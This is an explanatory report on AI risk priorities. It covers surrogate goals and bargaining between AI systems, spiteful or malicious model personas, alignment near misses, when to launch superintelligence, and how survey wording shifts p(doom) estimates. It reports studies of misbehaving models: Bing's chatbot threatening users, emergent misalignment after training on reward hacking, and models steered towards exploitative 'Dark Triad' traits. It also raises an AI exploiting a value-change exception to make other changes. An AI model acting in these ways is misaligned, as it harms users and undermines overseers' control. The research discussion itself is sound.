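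- a three-step procedure in which the model detects a surrogate threat, rewrites it as an ordinary one and responds to the rewritten version, each in a separate conversation
- the same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting

Fine-tuning and a three-step procedure worked about equally well, and both worked much better than the simple prompt. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects, because a scenario without a surrogate threat reaches the model unchanged. The experiment tested only the threatened side, so it doesn't show that a real threatener would believe the model has the surrogate goal and switch to threatening that instead. The fine-tuning used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models.

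Other work looks for changes that benefit both sides of a conflict. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies token games, in which players first promise what they will do for each combination of symbolic moves, then announce their moves. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments between the players. Its example is a version of Chicken, a game in which each player wants to dare while the other swerves.

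| Moves | Original payoffs | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The second player also has a move called Concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. A rational player would never choose it, but it produces a larger total than any other outcome. If the tokens show that the first player dares and the second swerves, the second concedes and the first gives her 3, so they end up with 5 and 3. If both tokens show "dare", the players draw lots to decide whether they really crash, with a 5-in-12 chance, or both swerve.

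Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so each player's incentives are the same as before. If the players act the same way as a result, neither can end up worse off, and they don't have to agree on who would have won the original game. In computer experiments with random games, payments made such improvements much more common. Real AI systems would still need a way to make binding promises.

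A planner who cares only about survival would place a high value on replacing a real war with a simulated one if the real war could kill everyone. She would see no value in a surrogate goal that only spares digital minds from torture.

### Keeping spite and sadism out of AI systems

A spiteful agent wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself, while a sadistic one wants others to suffer. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* explains that spite can make the losses from conflict seem smaller or victory more rewarding. Suppose a war would leave an AI 10 units worse off than a settlement and its rival 40 units worse off. An AI that cares only about its own share will settle, but one that values each unit of its rival's loss at more than a quarter of a unit of its own gain will fight.

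If AI ends up misaligned, the Center on Long-Term Risk would rather it be indifferent to people than malicious. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* therefore focuses on how malicious "personas" emerge. A persona is a set of traits that tend to occur together in the text a model learns from, so training that reinforces one trait may bring out others. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, for instance, briefly threatened its users and expressed jealousy of a user's wife.

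Researchers have found a related effect called emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour can become malicious in unrelated situations. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) reports that its staff helped with the original paper and two follow-ups. One follow-up found the effect after training on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. The other found that the effect can arise from training data that contain no misaligned behaviour.

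The Center also led work on inoculation prompting, in which developers explicitly ask for a bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to behave that way in general. Anthropic found that this prevents the wider misalignment that reward hacking can cause. In work still unpublished at the end of 2025, the Center investigated whether models become spiteful after training on games in which one player's gain is always another's loss.

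Two experiments from 2026 borrow psychology's "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026) used narrow fine-tuning to build misaligned models for study. *Exploitation Without Deception* (Berg and Lulla, 2026) instead amplified features inside Llama-3.3-70B that correspond to the three traits, and evaluated the model with five psychological instruments. In unfamiliar scenarios, the model became far more exploitative, aggressive and callous. The effect size was 10.62, meaning the average score moved by more than ten standard deviations. An effect can be that large because scores changed a lot or because they varied little to begin with.

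The steered model could still understand what others feel, as people with these traits often can. Testing whether an AI understands suffering would therefore not reveal whether it is willing to cause suffering. But the researchers amplified the traits deliberately, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often ordinary training would produce them.

*A Case for Model Persona Research* argues that preventing malicious personas probably reduces both existential risk and s-risk. But the two aims can conflict. An indifferent AI might kill people for their resources, while a sadistic one might keep them alive to torment them, so a planner who counts only survival would prefer the sadistic AI.

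### Keeping malevolent people from power

An AI that does what its owner wants is only as safe as its owner. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the Dark Triad traits and sadism tend to occur in the same people. Those who enjoy others' suffering may therefore also be unusually manipulative and eager for power. A ruler who is not a sadist could also create an s-risk, because he might believe, as many people do, that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, or he might use extreme punishments to display his power.

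AI companies could protect their systems from hackers and strengthen internal checks so that no malevolent person gains unchecked control. Governments could make democratic institutions more stable, and philosophers could argue against punishment for its own sake. The Center suggests that malevolent people may be easier to stop than a hostile AI because their behaviour is easier to predict. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* treats the relative power of sadism as only one factor behind s-risks, so stopping sadists would leave the other factors in place.

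A permanent dictatorship that tortures its subjects still counts as survival. A planner who looks only at survival would therefore support measures against malevolent rulers only to the extent that such rulers are more likely to start a war that kills everyone.

### Protecting digital minds

Owners who care about digital minds are more likely to give them decent lives, so campaigners could try to persuade more people to care about them before industries rely on minds that suffer. The Center on Long-Term Risk also sees a role for reducing political polarisation, since compromise would let even a minority of concerned voters win protections for digital minds.

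More concern for digital minds could backfire if people come to value digital lives and create many more of them. Suppose a campaign cuts the share of digital minds that are miserable from 2 to 1 per cent but also triples the total number of digital minds. There would be 50 per cent more miserable minds than without the campaign. Working to improve digital minds' conditions, rather than arguing for creating them, avoids some of this danger. None of these considerations would matter to someone who judges outcomes only by whether humans survive.

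### Near misses and designs that fail safely

Moral concern can also do harm if developers build it into an AI incorrectly. In a near miss, an AI aimed almost correctly at human values pays close attention to minds, so its mistakes can hurt them directly. *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* describes several ways this could happen:

- An AI told to create as many happy minds as possible misunderstands happiness and creates vast numbers of miserable ones.
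- Its developers fix a definition of suffering that leaves out simple, insect-like digital minds, which people then create in nature simulations.
- The AI carries out its makers' values faithfully, but they want to give everyone a vast share of space, including a few sadists.
- The AI protects people, so a rival threatens to hurt them to make it surrender resources.

Gloor thinks most failed attempts at alignment would lead to about as much suffering as an AI with random goals. A few could be much worse, and these may decide whether alignment research reduces suffering on average. Suppose an AI with unrelated goals causes 1 unit of suffering, a fully aligned one causes none, and a bad near miss causes *N*. Alignment research moves probability away from unrelated goals, and a share *q* of what it moves ends up in bad near misses. For each unit of probability moved, the change in expected suffering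 is

change = qN − 1

If a bad near miss is 50 times as bad as an AI with unrelated goals, the research increases suffering when *q* is above 2 per cent. Nobody has a reliable estimate of *q* or *N*. A planner who cares only about survival doesn't need these estimates, because she counts any near miss that leaves people alive as a success.

Fail-safe designs aim to reduce *q* or *N*. Gloor recommends against trying to make early AI systems embody human values completely. Developers could make an AI corrigible, so that people have longer to find and correct its flaws. They could train it to do what a human overseer would approve after long reflection. Or they could start with a low-impact AI that does little except stabilise the world and prevent arms races, leaving harder decisions for later.

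A surrogate goal might help here too. Suppose developers teach an AI that a certain harmless pattern of pebbles is worse than torture. If a bug made the AI pursue whatever it was meant to avoid, it might fill space with pebbles instead of suffering. The surrogate goal would fail if the bug reversed only the AI's attitude to torture, and even a working AI might waste effort preventing the pattern. If an AI with such a bug kills everyone, a planner who counts only survival would see no benefit in the surrogate goal.

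### When does alignment research reduce suffering?

Alignment research most clearly reduces suffering if the alternative is an indifferent AI that would simulate suffering animals or build sentient robot overseers for even a slight advantage. To avoid causing suffering, a compassionate AI could run fewer or less detailed simulations and accept slightly less efficient robots.

Alignment research might increase suffering if it produces AI that narrowly misses being aligned, if it gives cruel people an AI that obeys them, or if humans with an aligned AI spread sentient life without caring how it fares. The Center on Long-Term Risk concludes that alignment work is unlikely to be robustly good for reducing s-risks. Gloor is more optimistic. He thinks the work is roughly neutral or slightly positive if researchers pay little attention to the worst failures, and strongly positive if they take great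 care to avoid them.

He therefore rates AI policy and strategy very highly as a priority for people who mainly want to prevent suffering, because a careful and cooperative approach to AI would reduce arms races and rushed designs. He also favours research on bargaining and on alignment methods that avoid the worst failures. He thinks preventing extinction from pandemics or nuclear war looks unpromising. Making civilisation more likely to rebuild after a collapse would be harmful if it had no other effects, since the rebuilt civilisation might settle space with worse values. Food supplies that speed up a recovery without making it more likely could still do good by letting people rebuild from a stronger position.

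A planner who is unsure how much weight suffering deserves should look for projects that are worthwhile on both upside-focused and downside-focused views. Gloor's candidates include AI policy, careful AI safety research, international cooperation, concern for non-human minds and better institutional decision-making.

### Would safety researchers do the same work anyway?

If careful alignment research is good on both kinds of view, a focus on s-risks may change little. In one forum discussion, a participant claimed that if safety researchers cared only about s-risks, they would produce much the same research as they do now. Few safety researchers are trying to teach AI a complete set of human values, and some who study the idea are asking whether it is wise, since human values can include a belief in hell.

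A critic replied that even research on corrigibility is a step towards giving AI human values later, so it could make near misses more likely. The critic thought it about as likely as not that most alignment work increases s-risks. Another participant argued that people who prioritised s-risks would study conflict between AI systems much more, as the Center on Long-Term Risk does. The first participant answered that preventing conflict is a different task from making an individual AI safe, and that a world more worried about s-risks would do more of both.

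Gloor has made a related case to alignment researchers, whom he considers especially well placed to reduce s-risks. People entered the s-risk field because of their values, and few had specialised in how AI systems work. Yet the best safeguards may depend on understanding how training shapes an AI's goals and decisions. A researcher who expects alignment to fail could still use that knowledge to prevent the worst kinds of misaligned AI. Gloor also doubts that alignment researchers would prevent near misses by quitting, since companies would try to align their systems anyway. He would rather combine alignment work with targeted measures so that together they reduce s-risks.

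An organisation can be well placed to do this work without already doing it. The claim that nothing would change is most plausible for corrigibility, since both groups want people to be able to correct an AI. Emergent misalignment is another shared interest, as OpenAI and Anthropic have followed up that research. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* also names AI companies, government safety institutes and the wider safety community as the routes for many of its technical proposals.

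The claim is much less plausible for research that compares ways alignment could fail. Someone who considers every AI takeover equally worthless has no reason to make a misaligned AI indifferent instead of spiteful. One forum participant thought that researchers who took s-risks extremely seriously would spend more than 10 per cent of their time on how alignment schemes could fail, focusing particularly on keeping AI far from the worst outcomes. Even that modest change would matter if few people now do this work.

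### Little feedback and a chance of backfire

Researchers cannot observe an s-risk and learn from it, and they lack access to the future systems that worry them. The Center on Long-Term Risk admits that no particular path to catastrophe stands out as likely. People who search for the worst possible outcomes may convince themselves that those outcomes are probable. Experiments on current models provide some feedback, but DiGiovanni says it is unclear how well the results will apply to later systems. He also expects advanced AI systems to adopt safe Pareto improvements by default, so his agenda is valuable only if there is a real chance that they won't.

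Some safety rules could prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. If a company forbade its AI to change its values without human approval, and a war between AI systems then killed everyone, nobody would be left to approve the change. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans. He thinks this would add little risk of misalignment, but developers would have to make sure that an AI couldn't use the exception to justify other changes.

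Making conflict less harmful can also encourage recklessness, as insurance sometimes does. Suppose an AI has a 5 per cent chance of a conflict that would do 100 units of harm, so the expected harm is 5. A safe Pareto improvement cuts the harm to 10, but only half of the AI's possible rivals use it. If the AI's demands stay the same, expected harm falls to 2.75. If the AI demands more because it expects conflicts to do less harm, and this doubles the chance of conflict with every rival, expected harm rises to 5.5. DiGiovanni is studying which conditions would keep an AI's demands from rising.

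The Center on Long-Term Risk is also trying to work out when its research on personas and bargaining would do more harm than good. Much of that analysis is unpublished, so outside researchers and donors cannot check it.

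## What changes if only people alive today are counted?

Much of the case for preventing extinction or vast suffering depends on counting beings who do not exist yet. On a *person-affecting* view, an outcome matters only for how it affects people who already exist. Extinction is terrible on this view because it kills about eight billion people, but the loss of all later generations does not make it worse. Successful AI could be very valuable to those eight billion people if it cured diseases and reversed ageing.

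A planner who counts only people alive today will rank interventions differently. She would value a shelter that lets a few thousand people survive and rebuild civilisation only for those few thousand lives, though it could be one of the best investments for someone who cares about the far future. Medical research, which may do little for people a million years from now, becomes a serious alternative to AI safety.

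### How much risk is worth taking?

Suppose a person would live another 40 years without superintelligent AI. If someone builds it now and it goes well, she will live another *L* years, and if it goes badly, she will die at once. With a probability of doom *p*, she can expect (1 − p) × L years if it is built, which is more than 40 when

p < 1 − 40/L

| Years left if AI goes well (L) | Building it now adds to her expected years if doom is below |
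|---|---|
| 60 | 33% |
| 80 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 96% |
| 1,400 | 97% |

The last row uses the main assumption of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026). People could expect to live about 1,400 years if their yearly risk of death stayed at about 0.07 per cent, the level that healthy people in their early twenties face in rich countries.

The formula assumes that successful AI brings long life. If successful AI had only a 10 per cent chance of giving her 1,000 years and otherwise left her with 40, the average would be 136 years and the threshold would fall from 96 to 71 per cent. The formula also leaves out fates worse than death and gives a year of life nine centuries from now the same weight as next year.

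If only people alive today are counted, "doom" has to mean death rather than AI takeover. If Greenblatt is right that about half of all people would die in a takeover, a 40 per cent chance of takeover gives each person only about a 20 per cent chance of dying in one.

### How long is it worth waiting?

The formula compares building AI now with never building it, but people could also wait until it is safer. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation. Surgeons may improve if the patient waits, but the disease may kill him first.

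In his basic model, people have a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year before superintelligence and a 1-in-1,400 chance afterwards. Safety research lowers the risk of a catastrophic launch by a fixed proportion each year. Waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + λ)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after launch, and λ is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, λ is about 0.105 and p* is about 19 per cent. Someone who starts with a risk of 15 per cent should therefore launch immediately. The table gives the best waits from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

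| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait | Never launch |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |

A long wait makes sense only if the risk is high and progress in reducing it is fairly slow. If progress is fast, a short wait is enough to make the risk low, and if there is almost no progress, waiting achieves little.

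Bostrom then varies what people value. When the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, discounting the future at 3 per cent a year raises the best wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the best wait falls to 6.7 years. If people also value extra years somewhat less the more they already have, it rises to 8.4 years, and the remaining risk at launch is about 21 per cent.

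Discounting matters more when progress is slow. If research removes only 1 per cent of the risk each year, a 3 per cent discount rate raises the best wait from nothing to 29 years when the initial risk is 50 per cent. At the same discount rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 1.8 times as much as one of 40, so the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97 to 44 per cent.

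Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest when developers have a powerful system to study but have not yet released it. In one scenario, research then cuts the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for 0.3 years, 25 per cent for another year, 5 per cent for five years and 2 per cent after that. The best pause ends just as progress slows, after 0.3 years if the risk starts at 5 per cent, 1.3 years if it starts at 20 or 50 per cent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 per cent.

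His motto, "swift to harbor, slow to berth," means developing the system quickly, then pausing briefly before releasing it. Safety tests would let developers adjust the pause, releasing the system early if it keeps passing and waiting longer if it fails.

### The price of a year's delay

About 62 million people die each year, or 0.8 per cent of the world's population. Bostrom's basic model uses a death rate of 2.5 per cent, which would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year. The real rate is lower because most people alive today are far from old age, so the model overestimates how many would die during a short delay. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, a constant death rate of 0.8 per cent would make the best wait about 11 years instead of eight months. The actual best wait is somewhat shorter than 11 years because the death rate among people alive today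 will rise as they age.

In Bostrom's model, when the risk is 20 per cent, lowering it by one percentage point is worth about six months of delay, or nearly two years at the real death rate. His earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste*, counts all future lives and finds that a reduction of one percentage point is worth about ten million years of delay.

Even someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival should not wait that long if other dangers could destroy humanity in the meantime. In Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), the best time to launch is when another year of safety research would raise the chance of survival as much as another year of other dangers would lower it. The formula for p* still works if m₀ is the yearly risk of extinction from other causes and m₁ is zero. The table uses illustrative values: this risk is 0.1 per cent, and research removes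 a tenth of the AI risk each year.

| AI risk now | Best wait if only people alive now count | Best wait if only humanity's long-term survival counts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 16 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 38 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 42 years |

Two planners with the same p(doom) and the same forecast of safety progress can therefore disagree by decades about when to launch. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he worried that selfish people should accept an even higher risk.

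### Is economic growth worth the risk?

AI could also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but might kill everyone. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption per person. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, the expected loss from running the AI for another year is 6 per cent of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gain, so society should use it. At 2 per cent, the expected loss rises to 12 per cent and society should shut the AI down immediately.

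As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so at some point society should stop running the AI. When it should stop depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year and γ = 1, society should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would grow 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction would be 33 per cent. With γ = 2, society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 per cent.

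Jones's second model has a one-time risk of extinction when people start to use the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking if consumption then grows by 10 per cent a year instead of 2.

| γ | AI only speeds up growth | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, there is a ceiling on how much satisfaction consumption can give, so even infinite consumption would raise the limit only from 4.9 to 7.1 per cent. Extra years of life have no such ceiling in the model, so most of the case for taking a large risk depends on AI extending lives, as it does for Bostrom.

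Jones's model also counts people born later, so it is not purely person-affecting. Giving them more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on how AI affects death rates. With infinite consumption and γ = 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI leaves death rates unchanged, but raises it from 30 to 91 per cent if AI halves them, since later generations would live longer too. The model's only alternative to using the AI is never to use it, but Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) extends the model to include pauses. After fixing an error in his code in 2025, Houlden found that a pause is the best choice under some assumptions.

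### How much is survival worth in money?

MacAskill and Trammell value avoiding a 0.1 per cent risk to everyone in the United States at more than $1 trillion, counting only people alive today. They use a figure of $10 million per life, which reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. At that rate, removing the risk is worth $10,000 to each American, or about $3.4 trillion to a population of 340 million. They don't expect the country to spend that much.

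How much to spend on safety also depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that someone will build advanced AI and that it brings a 1 per cent risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. If future generations are given no weight, the best choice is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. By comparison, the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP to limit deaths from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of roughly 0.3 per cent.

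Nobody has measured how effectively money reduces the risk of extinction, so Jones tried 10 million random combinations of assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, and it was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of cases. It was zero in 33 per cent of cases, mostly where the risk was very low or the spending hardly reduced it. His results support a large budget only if effective projects exist.

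Counting one future generation as large as the present population raises the baseline result from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent. This strengthens the case for spending, which is already strong when only people alive today are counted. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies governments spending far more than they do now to reduce the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They think democratic governments cannot base policy on a longtermist argument, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today to reduce existential risk.

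### Objections to the framing

One online critic of Bostrom called the person-affecting view an exceptionally weak starting point. Taken strictly, the view implies that human extinction doesn't matter as long as everyone alive today lives out their life happily. Few people believe that, and governments don't act on it. Bostrom replied that he wanted to work out what the view implies and was not endorsing it as the whole truth. He thinks it could be part of a more plausible view, or one voice in a moral parliament.

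This is a fair defence of the calculation, but the critic also complained that Bostrom's wording often goes beyond it. In the paper's introduction, Bostrom calls surgery a better analogy for superintelligence than Russian roulette, which sounds like an overall verdict. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances.

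The surgery analogy also leaves out consent. A heart patient decides whether to risk his own life, but whoever launches a superintelligence risks everyone's. Suppose a launch has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone and otherwise leaves each person with 80 years to live. Someone with 10 years left gains life expectancy, because she would do so at any risk below 87.5 per cent. Someone with 60 years left loses, because his limit is 25 per cent. Bostrom recognises that the old, sick and poor have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable, and adds that giving priority to the worst off would favour launching sooner. But even if a launch would raise average life expectancy, it doesn't follow that anyone may impose the gamble on people who refuse it.

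Another doubt is whether very long lives are worth so much. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* describes a "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond that adds little. On this view, much of the gain from AI would disappear, and the young would have more to lose from an early launch. Bostrom replies that people may undervalue old age because it now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study shows that very old people value the time they have left, but it is weak evidence that an 800th year would be worth as much as a 40th.

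If medicine could extend lives without superintelligence, people alive today would lose much less by waiting for it. Bostrom accepts that an anti-ageing breakthrough could justify a considerably longer delay. A critic complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models safety progress in great detail.

### Why a long halt is harder to justify

Spending on safety takes some income from people alive today, while a long halt could deprive many of them of the chance to live much longer. Suppose a 50-year halt would eliminate the risk from AI. With Bostrom's death rates, the halt gives people alive today more expected years of life than launching now only if the present risk is above 69 per cent. A more realistic death rate would lower that threshold, but it would remain far above the threshold for someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival.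 If other dangers carry an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, that person should prefer the halt whenever the risk from AI is above 5 per cent.

People who expect little from life extension or discount the future heavily can defend a long halt without appealing to future generations, as Yudkowsky and Soares can. Someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent and expects AI to add centuries to people's lives would probably need to care about future generations, or object to imposing the risk without consent, to defend such a halt.

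How a government enforces a halt also matters. Bostrom warns that a halt could push AI development into military or secret programmes, require a totalitarian system of control, or become permanent by accident. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the halt, progress could be dangerously fast once it ended. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead for extra safety work, since that pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that the present lead is only a few months, so such a pause would be shorter than many of the waits in his table.

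## Does wording change the risks people report and the policies they support?

Whether it is better to launch a powerful AI or halt its development depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is. Most of the probabilities people quote are answers to survey or interview questions, and a different question can produce a different number even if nobody has changed their mind about AI.

### How AI researchers answer different versions

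In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI journals and conferences. Its main question about catastrophe concerns "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent sees one randomly chosen version. A separate question asks everyone how good or bad AI will be for humanity once machines outperform people at every task. One possible answer is "extremely bad", with extinction as the example. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the wordings and medians.

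| What respondents judged | Median in 2022 | Median in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 10% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | Not asked | 5% |
| The outcome is "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% |

The survey had 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The 10 per cent figure is strange because losing control of AI is only one way AI could ruin humanity, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. No respondent contradicted themselves, since different people answered the two versions. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* suggests the gap might be an accident, because the median was close to the divide between people who answered 5 per cent and those who answered 10.

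The 2023 results support part of this explanation. Between 41.2 and 51.4 per cent of respondents, depending on the version of the question, put the risk at 10 per cent or more, according to the study as quoted by IFLScience. A difference of about ten percentage points in that share was enough to double the median. But the gap went the same way in both years, so the wording may have had a modest but real effect. Perhaps the mention of lost control reminds people of a danger they overlook when thinking about AI in general.

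The latest edition has the same problem. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a median of 10 per cent for the basic version, twice the 2023 figure. The mean was 18.3 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) puts the 2023 mean at 16.2 per cent, so the mean rose by about two points. Someone could truthfully report that researchers' typical estimate had doubled, or that their average estimate had hardly changed.

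In the latest edition, 51 per cent of respondents across all three versions gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. If a few more people had answered 5 per cent, the combined median would have fallen below 10 per cent again. Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because their employers now publish less.

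Wording has a much larger effect on forecasts of when AI will arrive. In the latest edition, researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave 2098 when asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the answers should be close, but they are 56 years apart and AI Impacts doesn't know why. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the main limitations of expert surveys. A planner deciding how long to wait for safer AI might choose differently depending on which date she read.

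### Does the question plant the idea?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that many of its questions are written from the perspective of people who already fear an existential catastrophe. Some ask respondents to assume that machines will outperform humans at every task.

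AI Impacts also responds to the worry that frightened researchers were more likely to take part. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95 per cent of the people who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. This is good evidence that a committed minority didn't produce the result, but it doesn't fully answer Dietterich, because a question can suggest a danger to someone who had never thought about it.

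Researchers seldom raise existential risk themselves. Portfolio describes another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named it as their main concern when asked an open question. The 2024 AI Impacts respondents also worried more about other things when given a list, with 83 per cent saying that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

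None of this shows that the 10 per cent median is wrong. A person can believe that AI has a one-in-ten chance of ending or disempowering humanity and still worry more about misinformation, which she sees every day. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports a similar pattern in a Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers in October 2026. More than 40 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an AI catastrophe this century. As the main danger of the next ten years, 37.9 per cent chose malicious use and 28.2 per cent chose structural effects such as concentrated power. Fewer chose AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. The two questions cover different periods, so respondents might also expect the danger from wrong goals to come later.

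The definition of "catastrophe" matters too. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over several rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The examples of such an outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a disaster could easily be that large without threatening humanity's survival. When the experts assumed that governments and companies would take pragmatic precautions, the number of risks above 10 per cent fell to five.

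### Percentages or odds?

The Forecasting Research Institute found the largest effect of wording. It gave some people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". According to AI Impacts, their answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than answers given as ordinary percentages. A drop of six orders of magnitude would turn 5 per cent into 1 in 20 million.

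Because the people who gave odds also saw the examples, the comparison can't show which of the two changes mattered more. Either could affect the answer. Someone who thinks of a percentage as a whole number from 0 to 100 can only express a tiny risk as zero. The lightning example may suggest that the right answer is around one in several hundred thousand.

AI Impacts doubts that respondents who put the risk at 5 per cent actually think it is tiny. A researcher who believed the risk was one in a million and felt obliged to give a whole number would probably enter 0 or 1. Many respondents gave 10 per cent or much more, and it is hard to believe they all meant a fraction of 1 per cent. AI Impacts also points out that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give figures similar to, or slightly higher than, those of researchers who haven't. This argument is weaker, because people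 who are already worried may choose to think about the subject more.

AI Impacts knows of only one test that found such a large gap, but it is still a good reason to distrust any single figure for what the public believes. Many people probably have no number in mind until someone asks, and their answer then depends partly on the form of the question.

Whether this matters depends on the decision. In an earlier example, a policy that cut extinction risk by a tenth was worthwhile if the risk was above 0.5 per cent. If that policy guarded against disempowerment as well as extinction, the researchers' medians of 5 and 10 per cent would both justify it. A risk of 1 in 20 million wouldn't, so a government that relied on public estimates could reverse its decision by asking for odds instead of percentages.

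Any p(doom) also depends on the event and the deadline. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company who put the chance that AI kills every human within ten years at more than one in ten. The 10 per cent median in the AI Impacts survey includes disempowerment and has no deadline, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how much of its respondents' probability is for literal extinction, and some respondents wrote that they had other outcomes in mind.

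### When do people think extinction is uniquely bad?

People who agree about the probability of extinction may still disagree about how much worse it is than other disasters. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and British universities to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people and one that kills everyone. If extinction is uniquely bad, going from 80 per cent dead to everyone dead should be worse than going from no catastrophe to 80 per cent dead.

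Fewer than a quarter of participants in the basic version judged extinction uniquely bad. The share was higher when the victims were animals of another species, and when humanity died out because people could no longer have children rather than because they were killed. Prompting participants to think about the long-term consequences also raised it. The share was highest, at about three-quarters, when participants learned that survivors would go on to build a utopia.

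Participants in the basic version seem to have focused on the deaths, and losing 80 per cent of humanity already involves most of the deaths that extinction would cause. The other versions drew attention to the future that extinction would prevent. Some also changed the facts of the scenario, so the different answers need not be irrational. A person who thinks extinction is worse if it prevents a utopia is making the same judgement as a planner who multiplies the chance of survival by the value of the future. The experiments tested moral judgements about hypothetical catastrophes, so they can't show which AI policies people would support.

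### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics often argue that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as discrimination and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select only favourable results. Participants saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, and then rated their concerns.

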